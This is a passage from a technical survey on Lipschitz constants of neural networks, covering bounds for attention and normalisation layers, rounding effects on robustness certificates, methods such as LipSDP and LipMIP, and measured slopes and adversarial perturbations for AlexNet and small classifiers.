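Here P is the matrix of weights, X is the matrix of tokens, and M_i is the matrix of softmax's derivatives for token i. M_i is small when the weights concentrate on one token or spread evenly over many. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the true local constant is about 67. The bound of Castin and colleagues gives 625, the improved version gives 348, and the bound that uses the weights gives 134. In tests with 5000 ImageNet images on ViT-L, a large image transformer, this last bound was also tighter than the earlier ones in every layer and attention head. But it can grow in proportion to n, faster than √n.

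The growth with √n is unavoidable in the worst case. When V is the identity matrix, Castin and colleagues constructed inputs with a local Lipschitz constant of at least √(n − 1)/2, for all sequence lengths up to a limit that grows exponentially with R². That limit is extremely large in trained BERT and GPT-2 models. They also give a bound that does not depend on n, but it contains the factor e^(2||A||R²). When ||A||R² = 100, a low value for these models, the bound is about 10^89 times ||V||.

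Castin and colleagues used the power method to compute the local constant of individual attention layers on ordinary text. They fed BERT and an untrained GPT-2 passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news collection. The constant grew roughly like the fourth root of n, compared with √n on inputs designed to make it large. In the trained GPT-2, however, it sometimes grew faster than √n, which they attribute to longer passages having larger token vectors after normalisation. These growth rates may not hold for the much longer passages that models now handle.

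Steep inputs also become rarer as tokens grow. As we scale up a typical list of tokens, each token's attention settles on a single other token, and the weights stop responding to small changes. Castin and colleagues proved that, for all lists except a set of volume zero, the local constant falls as the tokens grow to at most about ||V||√n, a bound that doesn't depend on the radius. The exceptions include lists with a token at 0, like those in the proof by Kim and colleagues. This result fits the last column of the table, where the steep region shrinks as fast as the tokens grow.

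### Changing the attention formula

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the product in the score with minus the squared distance between the two tokens, after multiplying both by the same learned matrix. Distant tokens then get exponentially small weights, which limits the variance. For the tokens 0, s and −s and a matrix equal to 1, the variance under the first token's weights never exceeds 0.47, however large s is. This L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size, and the bound on it grows like √n · log n. Using different matrices for the two tokens would make the constant infinite again.

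Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, keep the product but subtract the attention average from the token in small steps. Their layer maps a token x to

x − η Σ_j P_j A x_j,

where the weights P_j come from the scores xᵀ A x_j. If x moves and the list x_j stays fixed, the derivative of the sum is the covariance matrix of the vectors A x_j, the many-dimensional version of the variance above. It stretches vectors by at most the largest ||A x_j||². Choosing η no larger than 2 divided by that number makes the layer 1-Lipschitz in x. For the three-token example with s = 100, η can be at most 0.0002, so large tokens force very small steps. The layer is also Lipschitz in the list, but with a constant that depends on the set of allowed tokens.

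Two other papers extend the bounds for normalised or otherwise bounded inputs. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) proves a finite constant for cross-attention, in which the tokens of one list attend to those of another, when both lists have fixed lengths. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) gives a bound for Sinkhorn attention that does not depend on sequence length. Sinkhorn attention rescales the weights to balance the attention each token receives as well as the attention it gives, so no single token can dominate all the outputs. This removes the cause of the √n. The bound also covers a gate, a learned factor that scales each head's output, by adding a term that contains 1/4, the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant.

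### Normalisation near zero

Normalisation layers keep attention's inputs bounded, but they can be very steep themselves. The 2013 paper already included one kind, contrast normalisation, which divides a vector by a power of its own length:

φ(x) = x / (ε + ||x||²)^γ.

The small positive constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. For γ between 0.5 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues give the Lipschitz bound ε^(−γ). To derive it, consider a tiny step away from x. A step perpendicular to x leaves the length of x almost unchanged, so the layer just multiplies the step by 1/(ε + ||x||²)^γ. A step along x also changes the denominator, which brings in the additional factor

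1 − 2γ ||x||² / (ε + ||x||²).

This factor lies between −1 and 1, so the layer multiplies the length of a small step from x by at most 1/(ε + ||x||²)^γ. This bound is largest at x = 0, where the layer reaches it, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly ε^(−γ). With ε = 0.00001, the constant is about 316 for γ = 0.5 and 100,000 for γ = 1.

Szegedy and colleagues then say that the norms of the dense and convolutional layers are enough for a conservative measure of the network's instability. This is true only if ε is at least 1, because otherwise each contrast-normalisation layer multiplies the product bound by a factor above 1.

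Layer normalisation, which many transformers use, subtracts from each token the mean of its d entries and divides the result x_c by the square root of its variance plus ε. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight g_i and adds a learned shift. The division can be rewritten as

x_c / √(||x_c||²/d + ε) = √d · x_c / √(||x_c||² + dε).

This is contrast normalisation with γ = 1/2 and dε in place of ε, multiplied by √d. Its constant is √d · (dε)^(−1/2) = ε^(−1/2), which doesn't depend on the width d. Subtracting the mean never increases a distance, so the whole layer's constant is at most max|g_i| / √ε. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives the same bound directly from the layer's derivatives. Kim and colleagues had earlier proved a bound about d times larger, which they called loose, but they measured distance by the largest change in any one entry. RMS normalisation doesn't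 subtract the mean, and its constant has the same upper bound.

*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the local constant of layer normalisation without the learned weights is 1/√(variance + ε) at a given input. It therefore depends on how spread out the entries are, not on their size. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example (100, 100, 100), a vector with large entries but no spread. The table shows the slope of layer normalisation from this vector to (100 + t, 100, 100 − t), with all learned weights equal to 1. In the last column, ε is 0 and the output at the starting point, which would be 0/0, is set to zero.

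| t | Slope with ε = 0.00001 | Slope with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 0.01 | 114 | 122 |
| 0.001 | 306 | 1,225 |
| 0.0001 | 316 | 12,247 |

Without ε, layer normalisation is discontinuous at inputs whose entries are all equal. For example, its outputs at (100 + t, 100, 100 − t) and (100 − t, 100, 100 + t) stay 3.46 apart however small t becomes. This failure occurs at small distances, but only near such inputs. RMS normalisation fails in the same way only near the zero vector. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) notes that practical implementations always include ε, which makes both layers Lipschitz everywhere. A theory that omits ε has to assume that the inputs stay away from these points. Batch normalisation does not have this problem after training, because it then uses a stored mean and variance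 and is an affine function of its input.

Whether a network comes near the bad points depends on its design. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* studies networks that apply the same block repeatedly and add a copy of the original input each time. Shrinking the block's current state while leaving this added input at its normal size could not bring the spread below about 0.8, and the block's local constant levelled off near 4.

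Normalisation followed by attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size, because normalisation bounds the inputs to attention. The product of the two layers' bounds can still be very large. With 100 tokens, ||A||R² = 100 and ε = 0.00001, it is about 2010 (from attention) × 316 (from normalisation), or more than 600,000, times ||V||. Both layers can also be steep on the same input. Normalisation is steepest for a token with almost no spread, and if the learned shift is zero, it maps that token close to 0. A token at 0 among widely spread tokens is the steep case for attention in the proof by Kim and colleagues.

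### Rounding

Everything so far treats a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000006 apart near 0.7 and about 0.000008 apart near 100. Every calculation rounds its result to one of these numbers.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on proofs about deployed networks, gives an example of rounding error. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters: in double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

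We can turn the first example into a function, f(x) = (x + 2^24) − 2^24. On the real numbers f(x) = x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In single precision with the usual rounding, x = 1 gives 0, but the next number above 1 gives 2. The inputs differ by about 0.00000012 and the outputs differ by 2, so the slope between the two points is about 17 million.

The function computed by a program that runs a network also has no finite Lipschitz constant, if we let the input be any real number and round it first. The output jumps wherever the rounded input changes enough to affect it. Two inputs on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close while their outputs differ by a fixed amount, so the slope between them has no upper limit. This happens at very small distances and for inputs of any size, though large intermediate values make the jumps bigger.

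Rounding is unlikely to explain the adversarial perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013. Their perturbations for AlexNet changed each pixel by about 0.0065 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly 100,000 times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 0.7.

Rounding can invalidate a certificate. A certified radius comes from a proof about real numbers, while a program computes both the radius and the classifier's answers with rounding errors. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for changes to the input that stay inside the certified radius and still alter the answer. Even under what they call a weak threat model, they succeeded in over 50% of cases on random linear classifiers. On MNIST, they succeeded in up to 23% of cases for a linear support vector machine and up to 15% for a neural network. Linear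 classifiers are an easy target because their certified radius can be exact, ending where the answer changes, so a tiny error is enough. The attack sometimes worked on the neural networks even though their certificates were conservative.

Jin and colleagues propose using interval arithmetic to fix this. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and at every step it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The true value always lies between them, so the program can safely report the lower bound of the radius.

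Another repair is to subtract the possible rounding error from the margin. Suppose rounding changes no score by more than δ. The true margin at the original input is then at least the computed margin minus 2δ, and computing the scores at the altered input can cost another 2δ. The radius becomes

(margin − 4δ) / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 4 and δ = 0.00001, this shortens the radius by only a thousandth of a percent. L must also be a true upper bound, so the program has to round it up. Proving a value of δ is harder, because δ depends on the precision and the order of the additions, and both can differ between machines.

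## Proved upper bounds for whole networks

The product bound multiplies the Lipschitz bounds of a network's layers, because in the worst case the layers' stretching factors multiply. It needs only one norm per layer, so anyone can compute it for a very large network. But it is often far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, and tighter bounds take much more computation.

### Why the product is too large

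Two ReLUs are enough to compute the absolute value:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The first layer sends x to the pair (x, −x) and has norm √2, or about 1.41. The second layer adds the two numbers after the ReLU and also has norm 1.41. The product bound is therefore 2, but the true constant is 1, because |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. The first layer and its ReLU together have an exact constant of 1, and using that constant still gives a bound of 1.41.

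For a deeper network, the derivative on each linear piece is a product of matrices:

W_K D_(K−1) W_(K−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1.

Each D is diagonal, with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. A network reaches its product bound only if, at every D, the most stretched output of one weight matrix points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most, even after D has set some of that output's entries to zero. These two directions are singular vectors of the two matrices, and ordinary training does not force them to match.

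Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much the mismatch reduces the overlap in an idealised case, where u and v are independent random directions in a layer with a very large number n of neurons. The D that maximises the overlap keeps only the neurons where u_i and v_i have the same sign, because the other products are negative. The entries of u and v behave like standard normal variables divided by √n. A standard normal variable has an average size of √(2/π), so the sizes of all n products u_i v_i add up to about 2/π. About half of this total comes from the positive products, which leaves an overlap of 1/π, or about 0.32.

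If each matrix also has one singular value far above the rest, every ReLU layer makes the product bound too large by a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four ReLU layers, so its bound is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. Real weight matrices have other large singular values, through which a signal can pass even when the top directions do not match. If the second singular value of each matrix is a tenth of the first, Scaman and Virmaux's theorem multiplies the product bound by 0.54 per ReLU layer instead of 0.32. If the second is half of the first, the theorem guarantees no improvement over the product bound.

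### How hard the exact constant is to compute

Finding the steepest piece of a ReLU network means finding the worst on/off pattern that occurs. Scaman and Virmaux proved that this is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. They start from the NP-hard problem of choosing a vector σ = (σ_1, …, σ_n), with entries between 0 and 1, to maximise Σ(h_i · σ)². They then build a network whose derivative matrix has this sum as its squared norm when its ReLUs have slopes σ_1, …, σ_n. The sum reaches its maximum when every σ_i is 0 or 1, so computing the network's Lipschitz constant would solve the original problem.

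Jordan and Dimakis's approximation theorem covers two non-Euclidean distances, the sum of the absolute changes and the largest single change. It assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that a standard logic problem has no algorithm faster than exponential. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the Lipschitz constant within a factor of d^(1−c) for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. The proof relies on the difficulty of approximating the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined.

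Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the Euclidean Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard once a network has two hidden layers. This follows from the NP-hardness of a simpler problem, deciding whether such a network outputs zero for every input. The network's Lipschitz constant is 0 if it outputs zero everywhere and positive if it does so only for some inputs. An algorithm with any guaranteed approximation factor would have to distinguish these cases, which would solve the simpler problem.

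Froese and colleagues consider the obvious method of listing all the linear pieces. A network with ℓ layers, n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces, so this bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20 neurons in each hidden layer, four layers and two inputs, the bound is 64 million pieces, which a computer can manage. With the 784 inputs of a handwritten digit image, the exponent rises from 6 to 2352. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method can do essentially better in the worst case.

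These theorems are about worst cases, and trained networks may be easier. The theorems also don't rule out valid upper bounds that aren't guaranteed to always be close to the true Lipschitz constant.

### Bounds that let every ReLU switch freely

Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip extends the product bound to any network that deep-learning software can differentiate. It goes through the computation one operation at a time. For each operation, it multiplies the largest possible derivative with respect to each earlier result by the bound already found for that result, then adds up these products. For a plain chain of layers, this gives the product bound. For a residual block, which adds its input x to a computed g(x), it gives 1 plus the bound for g. AutoLip can handle ImageNet-scale networks, but it gives no finite bound for standard attention with unbounded inputs, because the largest derivative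 is infinite.

Their second method, SeqLip, accounts for the mismatch between neighbouring layers. It splits each inner weight matrix between the ReLU layers on either side of it, giving each side the square roots of the singular values. For every ReLU layer, it finds the on/off pattern that gives the largest norm, and multiplies these norms. As Pintore and Després (2024) note in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, treating the layers separately means that their numbers of patterns are added instead of multiplied. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons each then require checking about 3 million patterns instead of 10^18.

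The full search is still impossible for a layer of several hundred neurons, so Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search that may not find the worst pattern. The result, Greedy SeqLip, is therefore an estimate of an upper bound and is not a proven bound by itself. It was within 1% of the full search's result wherever they could run both.

Pintore and Després also give a short proof of a bound by Combettes and Pesquet. Every D can be written as ½(I + Z), where I is the identity matrix and Z has norm at most 1. Multiplying out the derivative then gives a sum in which some neighbouring weight matrices meet directly, with no ReLU between them. For one hidden layer the bound is

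½ ( ||W_2 W_1|| + ||W_2|| · ||W_1|| ).

For |x|, the product W_2 W_1 is 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is ½(0 + 2) = 1, which is exact. The bound never exceeds the product bound, but with k ReLU layers it is at least the product bound divided by 2^k, because one of its terms always has that size. The number of terms doubles with each ReLU layer, reaching 512 for ten weight matrices and more than 500 trillion for fifty.

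SeqLip and the Combettes–Pesquet bound both allow on/off patterns that no input produces. The effect is easy to see in a network that computes x itself:

x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

This network's Lipschitz constant is 1, and exactly one of its ReLUs is on at any nonzero input. Both methods return 2 because they allow for both ReLUs being on together, which would give a slope of 2. They are exact for |x| only because the activation pattern with the steepest slope occurs for some input.

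### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and co-authors published in 2019, usually gives much tighter bounds than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. It relies on the fact that when a ReLU's input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b² ≤ ab.

For |x| the whole argument fits in a few lines. Suppose x changes by t. The inputs of the two ReLUs change by t and −t, and their outputs by b_1 and b_2, so

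b_1² ≤ t b_1 and b_2² ≤ −t b_2.

The network's output changes by b_1 + b_2. Writing s for b_1 − b_2, we get

(b_1 + b_2)² = 2(b_1² + b_2²) − s² ≤ 2ts − s² ≤ t².

The last step holds because (t − s)² is never negative. The output therefore changes by at most |t|, so the constant is at most 1.

This proof gave each ReLU's inequality a weight of 2. In a larger network, LipSDP finds the best weights, one for each neuron, by semidefinite programming, which is optimisation where a matrix built from the unknowns must have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) write out the version for one hidden layer in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*. The program finds the smallest ρ for which suitable weights exist, and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The bound may be larger than the constant, because suitable weights are sufficient to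 prove a bound but not necessary for it to hold. For the network that computes x, LipSDP also returns 2, since its inequalities allow both ReLUs to be on at once.

LipSDP runs in polynomial time, but its matrix has a row for every neuron. For one early layer of ResNet18, that means about 40 billion entries. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, replaced this large condition with a smaller one for each layer. They proved that the split does not loosen the bound for fully connected networks. Their method, GLipSDP, also describes a convolution through its kernel instead of its full matrix, which saves much more memory but can loosen the bound.

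Pauli and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. LipSDP was faster on fully connected networks of up to 8 layers, and GLipSDP was faster on deeper ones. On purely convolutional networks with 14 × 14 inputs, LipSDP ran out of memory on all but the smallest, which had two layers of 8 channels. GLipSDP gave a bound of 13.64 for an 18-layer residual network with dense layers, trained on MNIST. Sampling found a slope of 13.32, so the true constant lies between the two. The product bound was 25.97.

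The bounds were looser on larger networks. GLipSDP ran out of memory on a network with six convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. So Pauli and colleagues cut this network into parts, bounded each part, and multiplied the results. This took more than seven hours and gave a bound of 1273, compared with 2057 for the product bound and 31 for the largest sampled slope. LipLT, which needs no optimisation, gave a tighter bound of 787. All these networks are small by current standards, and Pauli and colleagues had trained them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to keep the constants reasonably low.

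Other successors to LipSDP also try to reduce its computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sorts them into methods that break the program into smaller ones and methods that rewrite it for simpler, gradient-based solvers, and concludes that all of them still scale much worse than the product bound. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) review several in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. EP-LipSDP keeps LipSDP's optimal bound. ECLipsE-Fast is faster than ECLipsE, but its bound is usually looser.

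The problem becomes smaller if we only want the local constant near one input. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, use a more accurate description of ReLU than LipSDP does, and add a test that can show the resulting bound is exact. Their optimization problems are too large to solve for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that gives identical outputs throughout a neighbourhood of the chosen input.

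### Exact values for small networks

Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP rules out the patterns that cannot occur. It gives every ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, ties it to the sign of the ReLU's input, and maximises the size of the gradient over a bounded region. A standard solver for integer programs then finds the exact constant for the two non-Euclidean distances. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. LipLP, a faster but looser version, lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1.

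The proof that LipMIP is exact requires the ReLUs' switching points to be in general position, which rules out certain coincidences. Almost all choices of weights meet this condition, but the network for x above does not, because both its ReLUs switch at 0.

Jordan and Dimakis used exact values to measure the errors of other methods. The table shows results for two kinds of small network, each with three hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons. The first kind distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, and the second was trained on synthetic data with ten inputs. FastLip identifies the ReLUs that cannot switch inside the region and bounds each entry of the gradient. According to Luo and colleagues, CLEVER samples gradients and uses extreme value statistics to extrapolate to their maximum.

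| Method | Result | Seconds (digits) | Error (digits) | Error (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | 0.33 | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 21 | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact value | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| LipLP | upper bound | 0.23 | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 21 | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | estimate | 0.022 | +120% | +99% |
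| Product bound | upper bound | under 0.001 | +213% | +997% |

The comparison puts LipSDP, SeqLip and the product bound at a disadvantage because they cover all possible inputs, while the exact value for the digits applies only to a box that extends 0.1 from an image in every pixel, where the network may be less steep than elsewhere. These three methods also measure Euclidean distance, so their results need a conversion that can loosen them further. On the synthetic data, where the region is the whole unit cube, LipSDP has the smallest error of the proved bounds. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the absolute errors of the other methods grew during a network's training.

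### How the gap grows with depth

Scaman and Virmaux trained networks of different depths, with 20 neurons in each hidden layer, on 15,000 points from a smooth random function of two variables. Because the networks had only two inputs, the researchers could search a fine grid for the steepest slope, which should be close to the true Lipschitz constant.

| Weight layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid | Product bound ÷ slope |
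|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

As depth increased from 4 to 10 layers, the steepest slope less than tripled, while the product bound grew almost 600-fold. The bound's excess over the steepest slope is a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 per ReLU layer when spread evenly. This is less than the factor of π in the idealised case, as expected when the other singular values are not negligible. SeqLip removes part of the excess, but its bound is still 144 times too large at 10 layers.

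For a 10-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the product bound was 4.5 million, and the steepest slope found by simulated annealing, a random search, was 108. The true gap is probably smaller, because the search can miss steeper slopes. On the 10-layer network in the table, the steepest slope it found was 5.8, compared with 17.1 on the grid.

Depth alone can therefore produce a product bound in the thousands or millions, even when the function the network has learned is gentle.

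### Four figures for AlexNet

Published layer norms for AlexNet give very different whole-network figures. The first two rows of the table show the product of the eight layer bounds in each of the two versions of the 2013 paper by Szegedy and co-authors. The last row shows the product of the convolution norms for the copy of AlexNet distributed with MatConvNet.

| Source of the norms | Layers included | Figure |
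|---|---|---|
| 2013 paper, early version | 5 convolutional, 3 dense | 5.6 million |
| 2013 paper, final version | 5 convolutional, 3 dense | 792,792 |
| AutoLip, different weights | whole network | 36.2 million |
| MatConvNet copy | 5 convolutional | about 2,500 |

Almost all of the difference between the first two rows comes from the revised bound for the first layer. AutoLip's figure is for a different set of weights, for which Greedy SeqLip gave 5.45 million.

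The last figure is small mainly because it uses pixel values from 0 to 255 and doesn't include the dense layers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it would exceed 600,000. The three dense layers in the 2013 table would multiply this by another 50, giving roughly 32 million, close to AutoLip's figure. This calculation mixes the weights of two networks, so it shows only that units and missing layers are enough to account for a gap of this size.

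None of these figures is a proved upper bound for the whole of AlexNet, because they leave out a factor of 2 for each of its three overlapping max-pooling layers. Including these factors raises 792,792 to 6.3 million, which still leaves out the normalisation layers.

The true constant is probably much lower than these upper bounds. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* reports computed bounds about a thousand times larger than numerical estimates of the local constants. Those estimates come from a limited number of inputs, so the networks may be steeper at others. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether the upper bounds for large networks are close to the true constants.

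### From a bound to a certified radius

An upper bound is most useful as a guarantee about a particular input. The certified radius is margin / (1.41 · L), where L is the upper bound, so halving L doubles the radius. For the 18-layer MNIST network above, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of 0.27 with the product bound and 0.52 with GLipSDP. An estimate such as Greedy SeqLip or CLEVER cannot replace L, because the certificate may be false if the estimate is too low.

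Two methods can enlarge the certified radius without changing the network. The first bounds the difference between two scores directly. In the last layer, this replaces √2 times the norm of the whole weight matrix with the length of the difference between two of its rows, which is never larger. The second uses a local constant L that holds only within a distance r of the input. The certified radius is then the smaller of r and margin / (√2 · L), since the proof doesn't apply beyond r.

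For AlexNet, the product bound gives almost nothing. With an assumed margin of 10 and L = 792,792, the radius is

10 / (1.41 × 792,792) ≈ 0.000009.

In an ordinary image file, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is one step in one value of one pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a distance of 0.0039, about 440 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore covers no image file except the original. The bound would have to be below about 1,800 for the certificate to cover even that one-step change with a margin of 10. Networks designed for certification have small constants from the start.

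The radius has the same units as the inputs for which L holds. Moving from the 0–1 pixel scale to 0–255 makes the radius 255 times larger, but the certificate covers the same images. Combining an L from one scale with a perturbation measured on the other would overstate or understate the certified robustness by a factor of 255. Many programs also subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If that deviation is 0.25, the bound for the original pixels is 4 times the bound computed from the weights alone.

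## Measured slopes at small and large distances

A network can be very steep over a tiny fraction of a grey level but much less steep over the distances at which its predictions change. This is true of AlexNet, whose adversarial perturbations are much larger than the distances over which it is steepest.

### AlexNet near a single image

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* measured the MatConvNet copy of AlexNet, from the pixels to the output of the last convolutional layer. This copy has no contrast normalisation. The slopes below are for pixels between 0 and 255, so they are 255 times smaller than they would be for pixels between 0 and 1.

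The network is affine near any one image, and Zou and colleagues computed the matrix of that affine piece directly. They ran the image through the network and recorded which ReLUs were on and which value each max-pooling window selected. They then deleted from each layer's matrix the rows whose outputs the ReLU or the pooling discards, along with the matching columns of the next layer's matrix. The product of the reduced matrices is the matrix of the affine piece. The largest singular value of this product is the local Lipschitz constant, and the corresponding singular vector is the steepest direction.

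For example, suppose the first layer turns a number x into 2x and −3x, and the second layer adds the two after a ReLU is applied to each. At x = 1 only the first ReLU is on, so we delete the second row of the first layer's matrix and the second column of the second layer's, and get a slope of 2. At x = −1 only the second ReLU is on, and the slope is −3.

For 500 random ImageNet photographs, the local Lipschitz constants of AlexNet lay between 0.2 and 1.6. Fifty photographs of a single class, the tench (a fish), covered the same range. Fifty images of random noise had constants that were much smaller on average and varied much less. Testing a network on noise would therefore make it look smoother than it is on photographs.

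### The slope between two photographs

Zou and colleagues also drew a million random pairs of ImageNet images and, for each pair, divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the images. The largest value of this ratio, the slope, was 0.00732, about 1/220 of the largest local constant. For GoogLeNet, the largest slope was 0.0484.

The straight line from one photograph to another crosses many linear pieces. The change in the output equals the difference between the photographs multiplied by the average of the pieces' matrices, weighted by the length of line in each piece. Each piece may be steep, but the steepest direction varies from piece to piece, so much of the steepness cancels in the average. The difference between two photographs is also unlikely to point in a steep direction.

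To check this explanation, they built a single matrix to approximate the average. They replaced each ReLU with multiplication by the fraction of the time that ReLUs in its layer are on, which fell from 41% in the first layer to 19% in the fifth, and replaced max-pooling with plain averaging. This wrongly treats the switching in different layers as independent. Even so, the matrix's norm was 0.0178, only 2.4 times the largest slope between photographs, so averaging over pieces seems to account for most of the gap.

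Much of the reduction in slope comes from the ReLUs. When Zou and colleagues replaced them all with the identity function and repeated the pairs experiment, the largest slope rose to 0.0908 for AlexNet and to 1,100 for GoogLeNet.

### Where AlexNet's answer changes

Between these two extremes, the slope depends on how far one moves. Zou and colleagues moved a distance h from an image in its steepest direction and computed the slope between the two points. This slope rises slowly towards the local constant as h shrinks. They associate the local steepness with distances of around 0.00001. The steepest part of the curve may therefore lie far below the smallest change that an image file can store, which is a distance of 1 on this scale.

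They then looked for the smallest h at which the full classifier changed its answer. For 50 images, it was on the order of 1,000. This is still a small change, about a hundredth of the length of the image vector, or 2.5 grey levels per colour value if spread evenly. In one example, the classifier's answer changed from king snake to loggerhead turtle. But at this distance the slope was far below the local constant.

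The answer changes only when the scores move far enough to use up the margin, and how far they move depends on the slope multiplied by h. A slope of 1 over a distance of 0.00001 moves the output by 0.00001, which is far too little to matter. If the slope stayed at 1 up to h = 1,000, the output of the last convolution would move by 1,000. The outputs for the million pairs of photographs all differ by less than that, because no two images are more than about 100,000 apart on this scale, and a slope of 0.00732 over that distance moves the output by only 732. The slope therefore has to fall well before h reaches 1,000.

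AlexNet is therefore steepest at distances far too small to produce adversarial examples. Its local Lipschitz constant is a poor guide to how large an adversarial perturbation must be, although the associated direction v is a good one to search.

This gap between scales is small in some networks, so how quickly the slope falls with distance has to be measured for each one. Khromov and Singh trained six small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and used a gradient-based search to perturb the training images by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, in the units of the network's input. For each network they compared the steepest slope over these perturbations with the largest local constant at the unperturbed images. The steepest slope was 118 and the largest local constant 148 in the narrowest network, compared with 87 and 106 in the widest. The ratio was about 80% in all six networks, although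 the two maxima may come from different images. On the small classifier that Tsuzuku and co-authors studied, local slopes likewise predicted the size of adversarial perturbations to within a factor of two.

### The perturbation searches of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues measured the distance directly, by searching for the shortest change that produced a chosen wrong answer. For an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for a change r that minimises

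c · |r| + loss(x + r, l),

while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the network gives the answer l, and c sets the price of a longer change. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, and adjusted c to find a change that was as short as possible but still produced the wrong answer. Because neural networks are not convex, the search can miss the shortest change. The lengths that it finds are therefore upper limits on the true distance to a wrong answer.

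The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. They measured the size of a change by its root mean square, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the length is 28 times the root mean square. The table compares the search with random noise on the same network, which had two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons and made no errors on its unaltered training images.

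| Change to the training images | Root mean square | Euclidean length | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 0.058 | 1.6 | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 8.4 | 5% |

Noise almost twice as long as the perturbations caused no errors at all, and noise five times as long caused few.

For AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065. Szegedy and colleagues state the root-mean-square formula only for MNIST, but if they used it here too, and the input had 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, the length is

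0.0065 × √150,528 ≈ 2.5.

If 0.0065 were instead the average absolute change, the length would be at least 2.5, because the root mean square is never smaller than that average. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, h = 1,000 is equivalent to 3.9 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. So the two methods give distances of similar size, even though they were applied to differently trained copies of AlexNet.

With an assumed margin of 10, the formula margin / (√2 · h) shows that AlexNet's slope along these perturbations is at least

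10 / (1.41 × 2.5) ≈ 2.8.

A perturbation of this length would prove a slope of 792,792, the product of the published layer bounds, only if the margin were about 2.8 million. The true slope could be well above 2.8, because the search may have missed shorter perturbations and was aimed at one wrong class (an ostrich, in the published examples) when another might have been closer. But nothing in the 2013 experiments requires a slope in the hundreds of thousands. A slope of about 3 is enough to make a classifier fragile if its margins are around 10 and its inputs have 150,000 values.

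### Random and adversarial directions

Gaussian noise of size 0.1 per pixel has a length of 2.8 on an MNIST image, but its component along any fixed direction is typically only 0.1, because the noise is spread over 784 dimensions. A search can find a perturbation of length 1.6 that lies entirely along the direction that lowers the margin fastest, which moves the image about 16 times as far in that direction as the noise does. A random step in n dimensions has only about 1/√n of its length along a given direction, which is 1/28 for MNIST and 1/388 for AlexNet.

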